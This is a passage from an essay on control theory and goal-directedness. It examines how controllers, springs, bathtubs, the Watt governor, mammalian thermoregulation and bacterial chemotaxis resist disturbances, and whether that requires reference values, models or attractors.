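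The stiffer band also shows how easy it is to misread a response, because it would halve the volunteer's movements without any change in the volunteer. In Marken's equations, when the reference value is constant, a good controller's output is roughly the disturbance with its sign reversed, divided by the strength of the output's effect on the controlled variable. That strength is a property of the environment. A psychologist who plots responses against stimuli may therefore believe that the curve describes the person, when it mostly describes the rubber band. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, follows Powers in calling this mistake the behavioural illusion.

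Watching someone's movements is evidently a poor substitute for disturbing them when you want to know what the person is doing. None of the 102 people who watched the video in the first study correctly guessed what the volunteer was doing, and in an online study only 26 of the 203 viewers who hadn't seen the demonstration before did so. Many thought he was drawing something. In a third study, five of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot gave the right answer, as did four of the 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen.

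### Where the guesses come from

The test begins with a guess, and Wilson's main objection to perceptual control theory is that it provides no principled way of making one. He works in ecological psychology, which studies the information that an animal's surroundings make available to it. He agrees that behaviour is closed-loop control, but says the theory doesn't explain what perceptual information is or which kinds a given task creates. Without that explanation, he thinks, its models only fit data.

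His best example is an experiment in which people turn two flags by moving their hands. They can turn the flags symmetrically or in opposite phase, but when they speed up in opposite phase, they often switch to turning them symmetrically. Marken built a model that controlled the angle between the flags, among other things. It reproduced some of the results but, as Marken acknowledged, not this switch. Wilson says the model failed because people instead control the relative timing of the two movements, which they perceive through the relative direction of motion.

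Marken models a baseball fielder who runs so that the ball's image doesn't move across his field of view (zero optical velocity). Wilson thinks that fielders instead keep the image's path straight. But Wilson observes that Marken's model also produces straight paths, even though it doesn't control for straightness, so a straight path isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The theory's defenders answered that they do specify the perceptions, one task at a time. One pointed to Powers's list of eleven levels of perception, which runs from simple intensities up to principles and "system concepts". He or she also said that a general theory needn't describe every environment in detail. Marken added that theories should be judged by how well they account for data, and that the search for controlled variables is a clear guide to research.

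Wilson is right that a list of levels doesn't identify which variable a fielder or a flag-turner controls. But this objection applies to the theory as an explanation of behaviour, and much less to the test. Wilson's own suggestion about relative direction is a guess at a controlled variable, and investigators could test it by disturbing that direction. A good account of the available information would save them from trying many useless variables, but they would still have to disturb the remaining ones.

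### A quantity and its rate of change

Investigators often can't disturb a system themselves. An economist usually can't disturb a country's economy, and a physiologist may have only a patient's past measurements. But disturbances still happened, and a controller that opposed them may have left traces in the record. The clearest trace follows from a fact about correlation that Kennaway proves.

Suppose a walker sets out from a village, goes up and down hills all day, and ends at the height where she started. Her height changes only because she climbs and descends, but over the whole walk it has zero correlation with her rate of climb. She passes every height as often on the way up as on the way down, so knowing her height doesn't help, on average, to predict whether she is climbing.

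The proof is short. Let x be any smoothly varying quantity, measured from its own average. Its correlation with its rate of change is the average of x times dx/dt, divided by the standard deviations of both. But x times dx/dt is the rate of change of x²/2, so over a record of length L its average is

(x²end − x²start) / 2L

If x ends where it started, the correlation is exactly zero. If x stays within some bounds, the top of the fraction can't grow beyond a fixed size, while the bottom grows with the length of the record as long as x keeps varying, so the correlation shrinks towards zero. The bounds matter because a quantity that grows exponentially correlates perfectly with its own rate of growth.

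Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor connected to a variable power supply. The current through the capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage, so changes in the voltage completely determine the current, but voltage and current are uncorrelated. A plot of measurements taken close together in time shows the connection. If the voltage varies at random and the measurements are too far apart, the connection is missing from all other statistics too.

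### The traces that integral control leaves

Kennaway's simplest simulation has an integral controller, whose output changes at a rate proportional to the error, in an environment where the output and the disturbance just add together. If u is the output, d the disturbance, p the controlled variable and r the reference value, the equations are

du/dt = H(r − p)

p = u + d

With r held at zero, p is proportional to the negative of the rate of change of u. The output and the controlled variable must therefore have zero correlation in the long run, although each directly affects the other. A good controller also keeps p close to zero, so u must be close to −d. The output is then nearly a mirror image of the disturbance, even though the controller doesn't sense the disturbance and the output doesn't affect it.

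Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds with a disturbance that varied over about a second and a controller that responded within about a hundredth of a second. The disturbance rejection ratio was 23.2. The first row of the table gives the correlations from this run. The other rows follow from the equations for a spring under a slowly changing force and for a proportional controller with no noise and a fixed reference value.

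| System | Opposing action and disturbance | Opposing action and variable | Disturbance and variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral controller | −0.999 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Spring, with its position as the variable | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Noise-free proportional controller | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation between the disturbance and the variable is 0.043, the reciprocal of the rejection ratio of 23.2. This follows algebraically because d equals p − u, and u and p are uncorrelated. The better the controller, the closer this correlation comes to zero. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length.

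The spring behaves differently because it has to move to push back. A force twice as large moves the mass twice as far, so the mass's position and the spring's opposing pull are both proportional to the force. A record of the force and the position is therefore enough to distinguish the spring from a good integral controller.

That isn't enough to distinguish the spring from a proportional controller. The controller's output is a fixed multiple of the error, so it too can push back only if the variable moves. Kennaway does report a simulated proportional controller whose output had a correlation of only −0.041 with the controlled variable. He describes the reference value in that run as constant, but it must have varied, because he also reports a correlation of 0.997 between it and the controlled variable. With a constant reference value, the output and the variable would have had a correlation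 of exactly −1.

Noise weakens the correlations but doesn't reliably distinguish the two rooms. Suppose that the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the error of the thermostat's thermometer drifts slowly with a standard deviation of half a degree. In the room with the proportional heater, the correlation between indoor and outdoor temperatures drops from 1 to about 0.74. The tank has no thermometer, but if the investigator's thermometer drifts by the same amount, the recorded correlation in the room with the tank drops to about 0.71, and the two rooms look much the same.

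### What the controller doesn't need to know

A controller's output can match the disturbance almost perfectly without the controller sensing the disturbance and calculating how to cancel it. The heater with the outdoor thermometer does work that way, and as long as only the weather changes, its record looks like that of an integral controller.

A feedback controller can be distinguished from a device that senses disturbances and cancels them when part of the disturbance can't be measured. In another of Kennaway's simulations, an observer could measure only the part of the disturbance that accounted for 90% of its variance. The integral controller's output still correlated with this part at −0.947, and the controlled variable had a standard deviation of 0.046. A device that sensed and perfectly cancelled only the measurable part would have left a standard deviation of 0.318, about seven times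 as large. If a variable is steadier than it would be with all the known disturbances cancelled, something is probably responding to the variable itself.

Someone who relies on correlations can also infer a sensor that doesn't exist. Kennaway imagines a candle burning next to a thermostat. The furnace burns less whenever the candle is lit, so an observer who didn't know about the thermostat might look for the part of the furnace that detects candles.

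### Causes that don't show up as correlations

Many methods for finding causes in recorded data assume faithfulness, which means that a causal connection will show up as a correlation. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, explains this as the converse of a principle researchers usually accept, that a correlation needs some causal explanation, such as one variable causing the other or both having a common cause. Without an assumption like faithfulness, the data could never rule out the hypothesis that every variable directly affects every other, because that hypothesis doesn't require any correlation to be zero.

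Everyone agrees that faithfulness can fail. For example, exercise burns calories but also makes people hungry, and if someone eats exactly as many extra calories as the exercise burned, the exercise has no net effect. The standard defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely, because if the strengths of two causal routes can take any value, only an infinitesimal share of the combinations will cancel.

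This defence doesn't work for a controller. An integral controller's output has zero correlation with the variable it controls at every gain for which the loop is stable, not just at a lucky combination of strengths, and collecting more data doesn't change this. Given the records of a well-heated house, a method that relied on faithfulness would link the weather to the furnace but wrongly show neither as related to the indoor temperature.

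Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference*, divide the faithfulness condition into weaker parts and show that researchers can test some of them against data. Kennaway replies that this doesn't help with his controllers, because their records fit a simple but wrong causal diagram. For the house, that diagram would have an arrow between the weather and the furnace, and none connecting either to the indoor temperature.

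Weinberger sees less of a problem. He thinks a brief disturbance to a well-regulated variable is no longer a cause of its value once the system has settled, so a missing correlation over long periods is no mistake. He recommends studying the disturbance's effects by measuring the system before it settles. This is good advice when the measurements can be faster than the controller and fairly free of noise. In Kennaway's simplest simulation, measuring the output often enough to calculate its rate of change would reveal a correlation of −1 between that rate and the controlled variable. But the zero correlation Kennaway found also occurs between measurements made at the same instant, however close together the instants are, so waiting for the system to settle doesn't cause it.

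Weinberger points out that a damped pendulum also violates faithfulness. A push today makes no difference to where the pendulum hangs tomorrow, although a chain of causes connects the two. The same is true of the marble in its bowl. So when the effect of a disturbance fades away, that is a sign of an attractor, but it isn't enough to infer a controller.

A system that keeps moving on its attractor can also hide causes. *When Dependence Disappears* describes a simplified population of predators and prey that alternates between collapse and recovery. It assumes that predator numbers have opposite effects on prey growth in the two phases. If the phases last equally long, these effects nearly cancel over the whole record, and predator numbers appear almost unrelated to prey growth. A single missing correlation is therefore poor evidence of control. The full pattern of an integral controller is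 more distinctive, because something must also mirror the disturbance.

### The bathtub that passes

Even the full pattern can occur without a controller, as it does in a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain, an example Weinberger takes from Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. If 12 litres a minute flow in and the drain lets out 0.6 litres a minute for every centimetre of depth, the water settles at 20 centimetres, where the outflow is also 12 litres a minute.

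If we now widen the drain so that it lets out 0.8 litres a minute per centimetre of depth, the outflow jumps to 16 litres a minute. The water level drops, which slows the outflow, until the tub settles at a depth of 15 centimetres with an outflow of 12 litres a minute. Widening the drain has permanently changed the depth but has had no lasting effect on the outflow. Someone who guessed that the tub was controlling its outflow would find that the disturbance had almost none of its predicted effect, and that the falling depth had exactly offset it.

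The equation explains why the resemblance is so close. If A is the volume of water in each centimetre of depth, h, then

A dh/dt = inflow − outflow

This has the same form as the equation for integral control. The depth accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow, as the controller's output accumulates the error, and the inflow takes the place of the reference value. If someone made small, slow, random changes to the drain's width for several days, the depth would fall as the drain widened and rise as it narrowed, while the outflow would correlate with hardly anything.

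A system can have an output with no lasting error after a disturbance without being a control system. Kennaway says of control systems that very small or zero lasting error is "almost their defining characteristic", and that the leaky bathtub isn't one. But when the tub's drain changes, the outflow returns to the rate of the inflow with no lasting error, because water that enters at a steady rate must eventually leave at the same rate unless the tub overflows. The same is true of any store that fills and drains until it settles.

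The tub has no way to sense its outflow. Weinberger considers what happens if someone holds the depth fixed by adding water from another source. With the wider drain, an extra 4 litres a minute would keep the water at 20 centimetres and the outflow at 16 litres a minute, so the opposition would end. But this removes the change in depth that produced the opposition, much as insulating the metal wall removed the heat. Blocking a sensor would mean interrupting a signal of the outflow while leaving the depth free to change. If someone attached a flow meter to the tub's drain, the water would still settle at 15 centimetres whatever the meter was made to read.

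## Looking for a reference value inside the system

The equations allow an observer to call 12 litres a minute the bathtub's reference value, or 20 degrees the reference value of the room heated by a tank. Neither label shows that the system has anything like a thermostat's dial.

Physiologists have argued over this for decades. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, describe two uses of the term "set point". Some physiologists mean a physical part or signal that the body compares with a measurement. Others mean only that the body resists departures from some value as if it had such a part or signal, and in that sense a marble in a bowl has a set point too.

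To show that a system has a set point in the stricter sense, we have to look inside it. We can pick a part that might hold the reference value, change only that part, and see whether the controlled variable settles at a new value. The dial passes this test, but so does the water in the tank, since the room settles 0.9 degrees higher if the water gets one degree warmer. So we also have to check how the part has its effect. Unlike the water, the dial supplies no heat and doesn't change when the room warms up. It affects the heater only through the difference between its setting and the thermometer's reading.

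A reference value is in the system if someone could change it separately, it stays the same when the controlled variable moves, and it affects the correction by being compared with a measurement. Watt's governor, the textbook example of feedback control, is hard to judge by these criteria.

### How the Watt governor works

When a steam engine drives several looms in a mill, connecting another loom adds to the load. Unless more steam comes in, the engine slows down and disturbs the looms already running. The governor has a vertical spindle that the engine turns, with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and the arms move a sleeve on the spindle, which partly closes the throttle valve in the steam pipe. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

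At a steady speed, the balls hang at a depth h below the hinge, where

h = g/ω²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute the depth is about 24.85 centimetres, however heavy the balls are.

The engine's speed changes whenever the turning force from the steam, S, differs from the turning force that the load takes up, L:

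I dω/dt = S − L

where I measures how hard it is to change the machinery's speed. Suppose the engine runs steadily at 60 turns a minute with a load of 100 newton metres, and the valve adds 50 newton metres of steam for every centimetre the balls drop. Then

S = 100 + 50(h − 24.85)

Now someone connects more looms and doubles the load. Without a governor, the steam's torque would stay at 100 newton metres and the engine would slow down until it stopped. With the governor, the balls drop until the torque reaches 200 newton metres. This happens when they hang 2 centimetres lower, which they do only at 57.7 turns a minute, so the engine stays at that speed until the load changes again. If someone disconnects all the looms, it settles at 62.6.

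Weinberger argues that the governor couldn't work any other way. The angle of the arms both measures the speed and sets the valve, so the valve can stay further open only if the engine stays slower. Many textbooks, including one whose equations make the equilibrium speed depend on the load, nevertheless say that the governor keeps the engine's speed constant. The governor is a proportional controller, and like the heater it leaves a lasting error.

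### Steam that follows the load

Weinberger draws the governor's causes and effects as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. While the engine is adjusting, steam and load determine how fast the speed changes. The speed determines the angle of the arms, and the angle determines the steam. The bathtub's graph has the same shape, with inflow in place of load, depth in place of speed and outflow in place of steam.

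A second graph describes the engine after it has settled, and its arrows run in a different order. The speed has stopped changing, so the steam must equal the load. The load therefore determines the steam, and the angle and the speed have to take whatever values supply that much steam. Similarly, the inflow to the tub determines the outflow, and the depth has to take whatever value produces that outflow. Weinberger concludes that the governor is better described as matching steam to load than as holding the speed constant, though he agrees that a narrow range of speeds is useful.

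This description is accurate, and it explains something the usual one leaves out. But a governor can match steam to load exactly and still control speed poorly. Suppose the valve added only 10 newton metres for each centimetre the balls dropped. When the load doubled, the steam would still double exactly, but the balls would have to drop 10 centimetres and the engine would slow to about 51 turns a minute, which a mill owner would not accept. To tell a good governor from a bad one, we still have to look at how much the speed varies.

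Weinberger's analysis also explains why forcing the speed to stay constant would be a mistake. If a powerful electric motor kept the mill's shaft turning at exactly the right speed, the governor's balls would never move, so the torque from the steam would stay at 100 newton metres whatever the load. If someone doubled the load, the motor would supply the other 100 newton metres without any help from the governor.

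The governor controls the steam only while the speed is free to vary, whereas philosophers of causation often equate controlling a variable with intervening to fix its value. Fixing the speed at one value after another would show how the valve responds to speed, but not what the whole loop does.

### The desired speed in the textbook

Textbooks also write the governor's equations with a "desired speed". Weinberger examines a version by the mathematician Edward Beltrami, in which the steam equals its value at the desired speed plus an amount that depends on how far the arms are from their position at that speed. The formula for S above has this form, and it makes 60 turns a minute the desired speed. But it's easy to rewrite:

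100 + 50(h − 24.85) = 200 + 50(h − 26.85)

The right-hand side gives the same steam at every height of the balls, so it describes the same governor, but its desired speed is 57.7 turns a minute. In Weinberger's general version of the point, the "desired" angle and the steam that goes with it both change when the load changes, and the two changes cancel in the final result. A textbook can therefore treat both as constants and still get the right answer. He calls the desired speed a placeholder, which doesn't refer to any part of the machine.

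Weinberger's description of the governor is more accurate than that of Bechtel and Bich, who describe it as having a set point fixed by its design. The design fixes the linkage between the arms and the valve. A mechanic who adjusts the linkage can make the engine run faster at every load, but this changes a whole schedule of speeds, one for each load, and none of those speeds is a set point.

The same rewriting works for the heater under proportional control, because 900(20 − T) equals 1,800 + 900(18 − T). From the equation alone, 18 degrees could equally be the reference value instead of 20. To tell which it is, we have to look inside the controller. In a typical electronic one, the dial produces one voltage, the thermometer produces another, and an amplifier responds to the difference. If we disconnect the thermometer, we can still measure the dial's voltage. The governor has no part that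 keeps indicating 60 turns a minute while the balls rise and fall.

### Whether integral control needs a stored reference

Weinberger proposes a way to tell when a set point is part of a system and not just a way of describing it. He argues that an integral controller, unlike a proportional one, must track its set point internally because it has to keep a record of how far its variable has been from the value it returns to.

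Integral control does settle which number is special. In the room with integral control, the accumulated output q rises by 250(20 − T) watts per hour, which is zero only at 20 degrees, however we rewrite the expression. But this doesn't mean that some part of the system must store the number. The mass on a spring also returns to a velocity of exactly zero, yet nothing in the spring stores a zero to compare the velocity with.

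Zero might be a special case, since subtracting zero takes no machinery, so suppose we attach the far end of the spring to a cart that moves at a steady one centimetre per second. Once the mass stops bobbing, it also moves at exactly one centimetre per second, whatever constant force acts on it. The cart's speed now acts as the reference value, and changing it changes the speed at which the mass settles. But the cart works by pulling on the mass through the spring, which pulls back on the cart just as hard, and nothing measures either speed. Like the tank of water, the cart has to supply the correction itself.

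Returning to one exact value and containing a reference value are therefore separate properties, and a system can have either without the other:

| System | Returns to the same value under any constant load | Compares a measurement with a separate reference |
|---|---|---|
| Heater, proportional control | No | Yes |
| Heater, integral control | Yes | Yes |
| Watt governor | No | No |
| Mass on a spring, with velocity as the variable | Yes | No |

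Weinberger's test sorts systems by the middle column. Someone who wants to know whether a reference value is physically there needs the last one.

### The set point for body temperature

Finding a reference value inside a system is harder when nobody has a wiring diagram. Bechtel and Bich's main example is the control of body temperature in mammals. Much of this control involves the preoptic area, a region in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. If an experimenter warms or cools this area, the animal pants or shivers, so the area evidently contains something like a thermometer.

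In 1965 the physiologist H. T. Hammel proposed that the hypothalamus also contains the reference value. In his model, the body's response is proportional to the difference between the temperature of the hypothalamus and a set temperature. Some neurons fire faster when they are warm. Others are insensitive to temperature and provide a steady signal for comparison, and a third group drives the gain or loss of heat. Such a reference is a set point in the stricter sense, and anatomists can look for it.

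Hammel and colleagues also found that the set point seemed to vary. In dogs it was about 41 degrees in surroundings of 13.3 degrees, and 38.8 in surroundings of 23. Hammel suggested that cold receptors in the skin raise the set point. But as with the governor, the equation can be written another way. Cold skin could add a fixed amount directly to the heating response without changing any reference value. In a proportional model the result would be identical, so we can't tell which is right by measuring temperature and heat production.

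The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argues from the anatomy that there is no central set point. The neurons in the preoptic area that combine temperature signals from the skin and the brain also send the area's output. He finds no earlier stage at which the combined signal could be compared with a reference value. On his account, body temperature is a *balance point* that results from several largely independent loops, such as one that makes brown fat produce heat. Older experiments also support this view. Rats with damage to the preoptic area had impaired automatic responses to heat and cold, but still coped with both through their behaviour.

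A house can work like this too. Suppose a heater comes on below 19 degrees and a separate air conditioner comes on above 21. The indoor temperature might average 20 over the year, although neither device is set to 20. Unlike the bathtub, though, the house has devices that each compare a reading with their own threshold. Romanovsky's argument similarly counts against one central reference value, but not against several local ones. He also endorses a proposal that each temperature sensor acts as a small thermostat.

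Kazuyuki Kanosue and colleagues accept that the loops are largely independent but object to the term "balance point" because it would apply to any temperature at which the body stabilised, even if nothing was regulating it. They prefer "regulated core temperature", which is a reasonable name for what we can establish by disturbing an animal and watching it respond, and doesn't commit us to a central reference value.

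Fever could help show whether the body has one central reference value for temperature. People with a fever shiver and pile on blankets until they are hotter than normal. If there is a central reference value, raising it should shift the thresholds for shivering, sweating and blood flow to the skin together. But separate thresholds might also shift together if the chemical signals of an infection act on all of them, so a joint shift is only weak evidence for a central value. A drug or illness that moved only one threshold would be stronger evidence against one.

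### Integral control in a bacterium

Biologists know the parts of the control loop that steers the bacterium *E. coli* in much more detail. The bacterium swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles, which turns it in a random new direction. When its receptors detect more of an attractive chemical, they become less active. The bacterium then tumbles less often, so it tends to keep swimming towards the source. If the concentration stays high, the tumbling rate soon returns to its earlier level. This *adaptation* keeps the bacterium sensitive to further changes.

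Earlier models reproduced the exact return only if the reaction rates had just the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, presented a model without this requirement. When they randomly raised or lowered every rate and protein concentration by a factor of two, over 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Their adaptation times varied much more. Alon, Surette and colleagues then varied the protein concentrations in real bacteria. The steady behaviour and the adaptation time changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not.

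The model depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more active. An enzyme called CheR adds tags at a constant rate, because it is already working as fast as it can. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, but only from active receptors. In a simplified version where each receptor carries at most one tag, let M be the number of tagged receptors and A the total activity. Then

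dM/dt = VR − VB A/(K + A)

where VR is the rate at which CheR adds tags, VB is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. The number of tags stops changing only when the two rates are equal, which happens at the activity

A* = K VR/(VB − VR)

The attractant's concentration doesn't appear in this formula. When more attractant arrives, receptor activity falls below A*, so CheB removes fewer tags. Tags then build up and raise the activity until it returns to A*.

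The number of tags therefore integrates the difference between a constant rate and one that depends on activity, much as q accumulates the temperature error in the heated room. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral control is built into the structure of the model. They also argued that any system needs some form of it to adapt perfectly and robustly. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level and activity* describes the usual way to build an integrator from molecules. The output changes how fast a molecule forms, and the molecule breaks down at a constant rate regardless of how much of it there is.

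It is less clear whether anything in the cell is a comparator. Barkai and Leibler describe activity as "continuously compared to a reference", but no molecule stores the value A*. A* is the activity at which the two rates cancel, and it depends on how much of each enzyme the cell contains. If VB is three times VR, for example, A* is half of K. Doubling the amount of CheR would then quadruple A* to twice K, and the bacterium would adapt just as exactly to the new level. Barkai and Leibler suggest that cells could adjust their activity in this way over longer periods. Chance differences in the small number of CheR molecules could also explain why genetically identical bacteria tumble at different rates.

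As with water in the bathtub, tags arrive at a constant rate, and the rate at which they leave always returns to the rate at which they arrive. But water leaving a tub necessarily lowers the level, whereas an active receptor doesn't have to lose its tags. If a mutation made CheB remove tags from active and inactive receptors alike, the number of tags in the model would settle at a fixed level, and activity would stay low for as long as the attractant was there. The receptors would still control tumbling, and the enzymes would still add and remove tags. The mutation would block only the sensing of activity, and no change to the tub's outflow could do the same.

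The closest thing to a reference value in the cell is the rate at which CheR adds tags to the receptors. This rate depends on the amount of CheR but not on the receptors' activity. It acts through its difference from the rate at which tags are removed, which does reflect activity. The number of tags on the receptors changes by this difference, so the tags both subtract one rate from the other and accumulate the result. The bacterium therefore has a reference value and a comparison, although it has no separate comparator and its reference is a rate of adding tags rather than a level of activity.

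### Whether a controller needs a model

Some theorists argue that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, which is much more than a reference value. Kennaway disagrees, and says that an ordinary thermostat contains no model. He defines a model as something whose parts relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the real thing do. A proportional controller has a reading, a reference value and a rule for multiplying the difference between them by a constant. None of these corresponds to the walls, the weather or the effect of the heater on the room. The designer had to know that heaters warm rooms, but nothing in the thermostat represents that fact. If an electrician connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep the air conditioner running in a cold room.

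The thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature of the room, so one might object that it is a very simple model. Kennaway answers that a thermometer on its own has this model too, and it controls nothing. The thermostat controls the temperature because of its rule for switching the heater, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

Some controllers do contain models in Kennaway's sense. Engineers sometimes use a Smith predictor when a correction takes a long time to have any effect. It simulates the process as it runs and uses the result to set its next output. If someone unplugged the heater it controlled, the simulated temperature would keep rising while the room cooled. Nothing in a thermostat behaves like this, so it is easy to tell a thermostat from a Smith predictor.

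*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the best-known argument that controllers need models. Conant and Ashby imagine a system in which events occur with fixed probabilities and a regulator responds to each one. The event and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator may respond differently to the same event on different occasions. It succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the outcome's entropy. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

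Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator's responses to an event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it isn't one of the most successful. In the most successful regulators, then, every response to a given event leads to the same outcome, and the regulator can keep just one of those responses without doing any worse. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

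The proof is sound, but this is a very weak kind of model, because the rule can assign the same response to every event. A locked door keeps a room empty whoever tries the handle, so by this standard it is a model of the visitors. The measure of success is also odd, because a heater that always brought a room to exactly 40 degrees would do as well as one that always brought it to 20. Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and other things, and remarked that they could apparently make their title true just by adjusting the definitions.

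So the theorem doesn't contradict Kennaway. A thermostat has a rule that assigns a heater setting to each temperature reading. Conant and Ashby would call this rule a model, but Kennaway would not. Their further conclusion, that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, is justified only if "model" has Conant and Ashby's weak meaning.

They also considered feedback primitive, because an error has to occur before the controller can correct it. They preferred regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly. If someone blows ice-cold air at a cow, they write, the temperature in its brain goes up without first going down, because its skin senses the cold and its body produces heat in advance. The proof covers both kinds of regulator, but it doesn't show that either kind simulates anything.

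Control engineers have a different result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. It applies when the disturbance follows a known pattern, such as a constant or a wave of a certain period, and the controller must bring the error to zero even if the properties of the process change slightly. Such a controller must contain a part that can produce the same pattern by itself, and the error must drive that part.

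If the disturbance is constant, the controller needs a part that can stay at any constant value when there is no error, which is what an integrator does. It needs this part only if control must survive small changes. The heater with an outdoor thermometer had no integrator, and it kept the room at exactly 20 degrees until someone opened a window.

An integrator can't fully cancel every pattern of disturbance. If the outdoor temperature swings by 10 degrees either way each day, the room under integral control still swings by about 0.8 degrees. To remove this error completely, the controller would need something that oscillates with a period of 24 hours even when there is no error.

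Animals have internal daily rhythms, though not necessarily for this purpose. Bechtel and Bich describe an experiment in which the circadian biologist Martin Moore-Ede delayed a squirrel monkey's night by eight hours. The next morning, its body temperature rose about 70% of the way to its daytime level at the old time, and the rest of the way only after the lights came on. Something in the monkey had kept to the old schedule, as we would expect if it had an internal model of day and night.

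Under the internal model principle, a model of a constant disturbance only has to be something that can stay constant. The stretch of a spring stays constant once the mass on it stops moving, so even a spring contains an internal model in the engineers' sense. In a room's heating controller, the model represents the disturbance and includes nothing about the walls or the heater. The principle explains why robust adaptation in bacteria needs integral control, but it can't be used to tell a controller from a passive system.

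### Whether the governor represents anything

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to argue that a system can do without representations. As Weinberger summarises the argument, someone who thought of regulating an engine's speed as a computation would design one unit to measure the speed and another to adjust the steam. The governor has no such separate units, so van Gelder concluded that it contains no representation of the speed. He suggested that minds might work without representations too.

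The position of the balls works as a reading of the engine's speed, even though there is no separate measuring unit. We can check this by interfering with the arms, as we did with the thermometer. Suppose the engine is running at 60 turns a minute and someone holds the balls one centimetre higher than its speed alone would put them. The steam's torque falls by 50 newton metres, although the engine wasn't going too fast. If the person keeps up the one-centimetre shift, the engine slows until it settles at about 58.8 turns a minute.

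Whether a reading counts as a representation depends on one's theory of representation. If a reading is enough, van Gelder was wrong about the governor. But he was right if a system must be able to use a representation when the thing it stands for is absent, because the balls fall as soon as the engine stops and the governor keeps no record of the engine's earlier speed.

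## Judging whether an attractor is enough for a goal

Watt's governor has no part that stands for the right speed, and the body may have no central reference value for its temperature. Yet the governor keeps the engine near one speed, and few people would deny that a shivering animal is keeping itself warm. If a system can pursue a goal without a stored reference value, perhaps it doesn't need a controller either, and an attractor is enough.

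The view that an attractor is enough for a goal has several strengths. Anyone can test for a goal from outside, by moving a system and seeing where it goes, and the test doesn't require future events to cause present ones. The view covers trees, builders and computer programs, which work very differently inside. It also covers every controller that holds its variable steady, since such a controller gives the whole loop an attractor. It implies that the marble has a goal too, but a defender can reply that the goal is very simple and that we are reluctant to call it one only out of habit, just as people were used to calling whales fish before zoologists decided otherwise.

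Okasha gives this reply some support. He points out that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those examples. He doubts this assumption, partly because "goal-directed" isn't a technical term in biology. If our judgments about which processes are goal-directed are unreliable, the fact that nobody calls the marble goal-directed is only weak evidence that it isn't.

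The view has more trouble with failure. When it is −20 degrees outside, the room with the 3,000-watt heater settles at 10 degrees, and it returns to 10 after someone airs it. Its attractor is therefore at 10 degrees, which the view would count as the goal, although the thermostat is set to 20 and the heater is running at full power. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* makes the general objection that a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal. A defender could answer that the goal is the attractor the system has when it works properly, but that requires a standard of working properly, which the attractor doesn't provide.

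Death is an even worse case for the view. Every living body eventually dies and stays dead, so death is an attractor with an enormous basin, but hardly anyone would call it the goal of being alive. Most defenders of the view have therefore added a further condition.

### Nagel's third condition

Nagel used *plasticity* to mean reaching the same end from several starting points or by several routes, and *persistence* to mean adjusting to disturbances. Bedau retells Nagel's main example, the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Kidneys take water out of the blood and muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in a way that restores the level.

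The marble is plastic and persistent too. Nagel admitted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would meet these two conditions, which would make the concept of goal-directedness "superfluous". He therefore added a third condition from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one could occur with any value of the others at the same moment.

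Suppose the marble's bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 20 centimetres. When the marble is 2 centimetres from the middle, the push back towards the middle is a tenth of its weight, and at 4 centimetres it is a fifth. The marble's position and the push are not independent, because gravity and the shape of the bowl allow only one push at each position. In the heated room, the heater gives out 1,800 watts at 18 degrees only because the controller makes it do so. No law of nature connects that temperature with that output, and the heater could instead give out nothing or 3,000 watts.

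But while the controller is working, 18 degrees always goes with 1,800 watts. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised this problem. A system compensates well when its corrections match its disturbances, so requiring independence would exclude the systems Nagel wanted to include. Nagel replied that we should set aside any match that the system itself brings about. He wrote that if we unhitch a Watt governor from its engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms.

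Bedau answers that one can dismantle a bowl too. If someone smashes it or slices off its sides, the marble's position no longer determines a push towards the middle, so the marble also meets the condition. He considers several other readings of the condition and uses a pendulum as a counterexample to most of them. A bob on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has two independent variables. A steel bob swinging above a magnet has two independent forces that return it to the middle. Requiring the causes to be complicated and indirect doesn't help, because one could let the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature of the rubber band.

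These examples work against the readings Bedau considers, but a thermostat, unlike a bowl, has a part that still works after it is disconnected. Once the bowl is in pieces, nothing pushes the marble towards the middle. If someone cuts the wire from the thermometer, the heater can still heat, and a person can set it to any output by hand. Similarly, the hormone vasopressin makes kidneys hold back water, and an injection of it makes them do so even when the blood is already too dilute.

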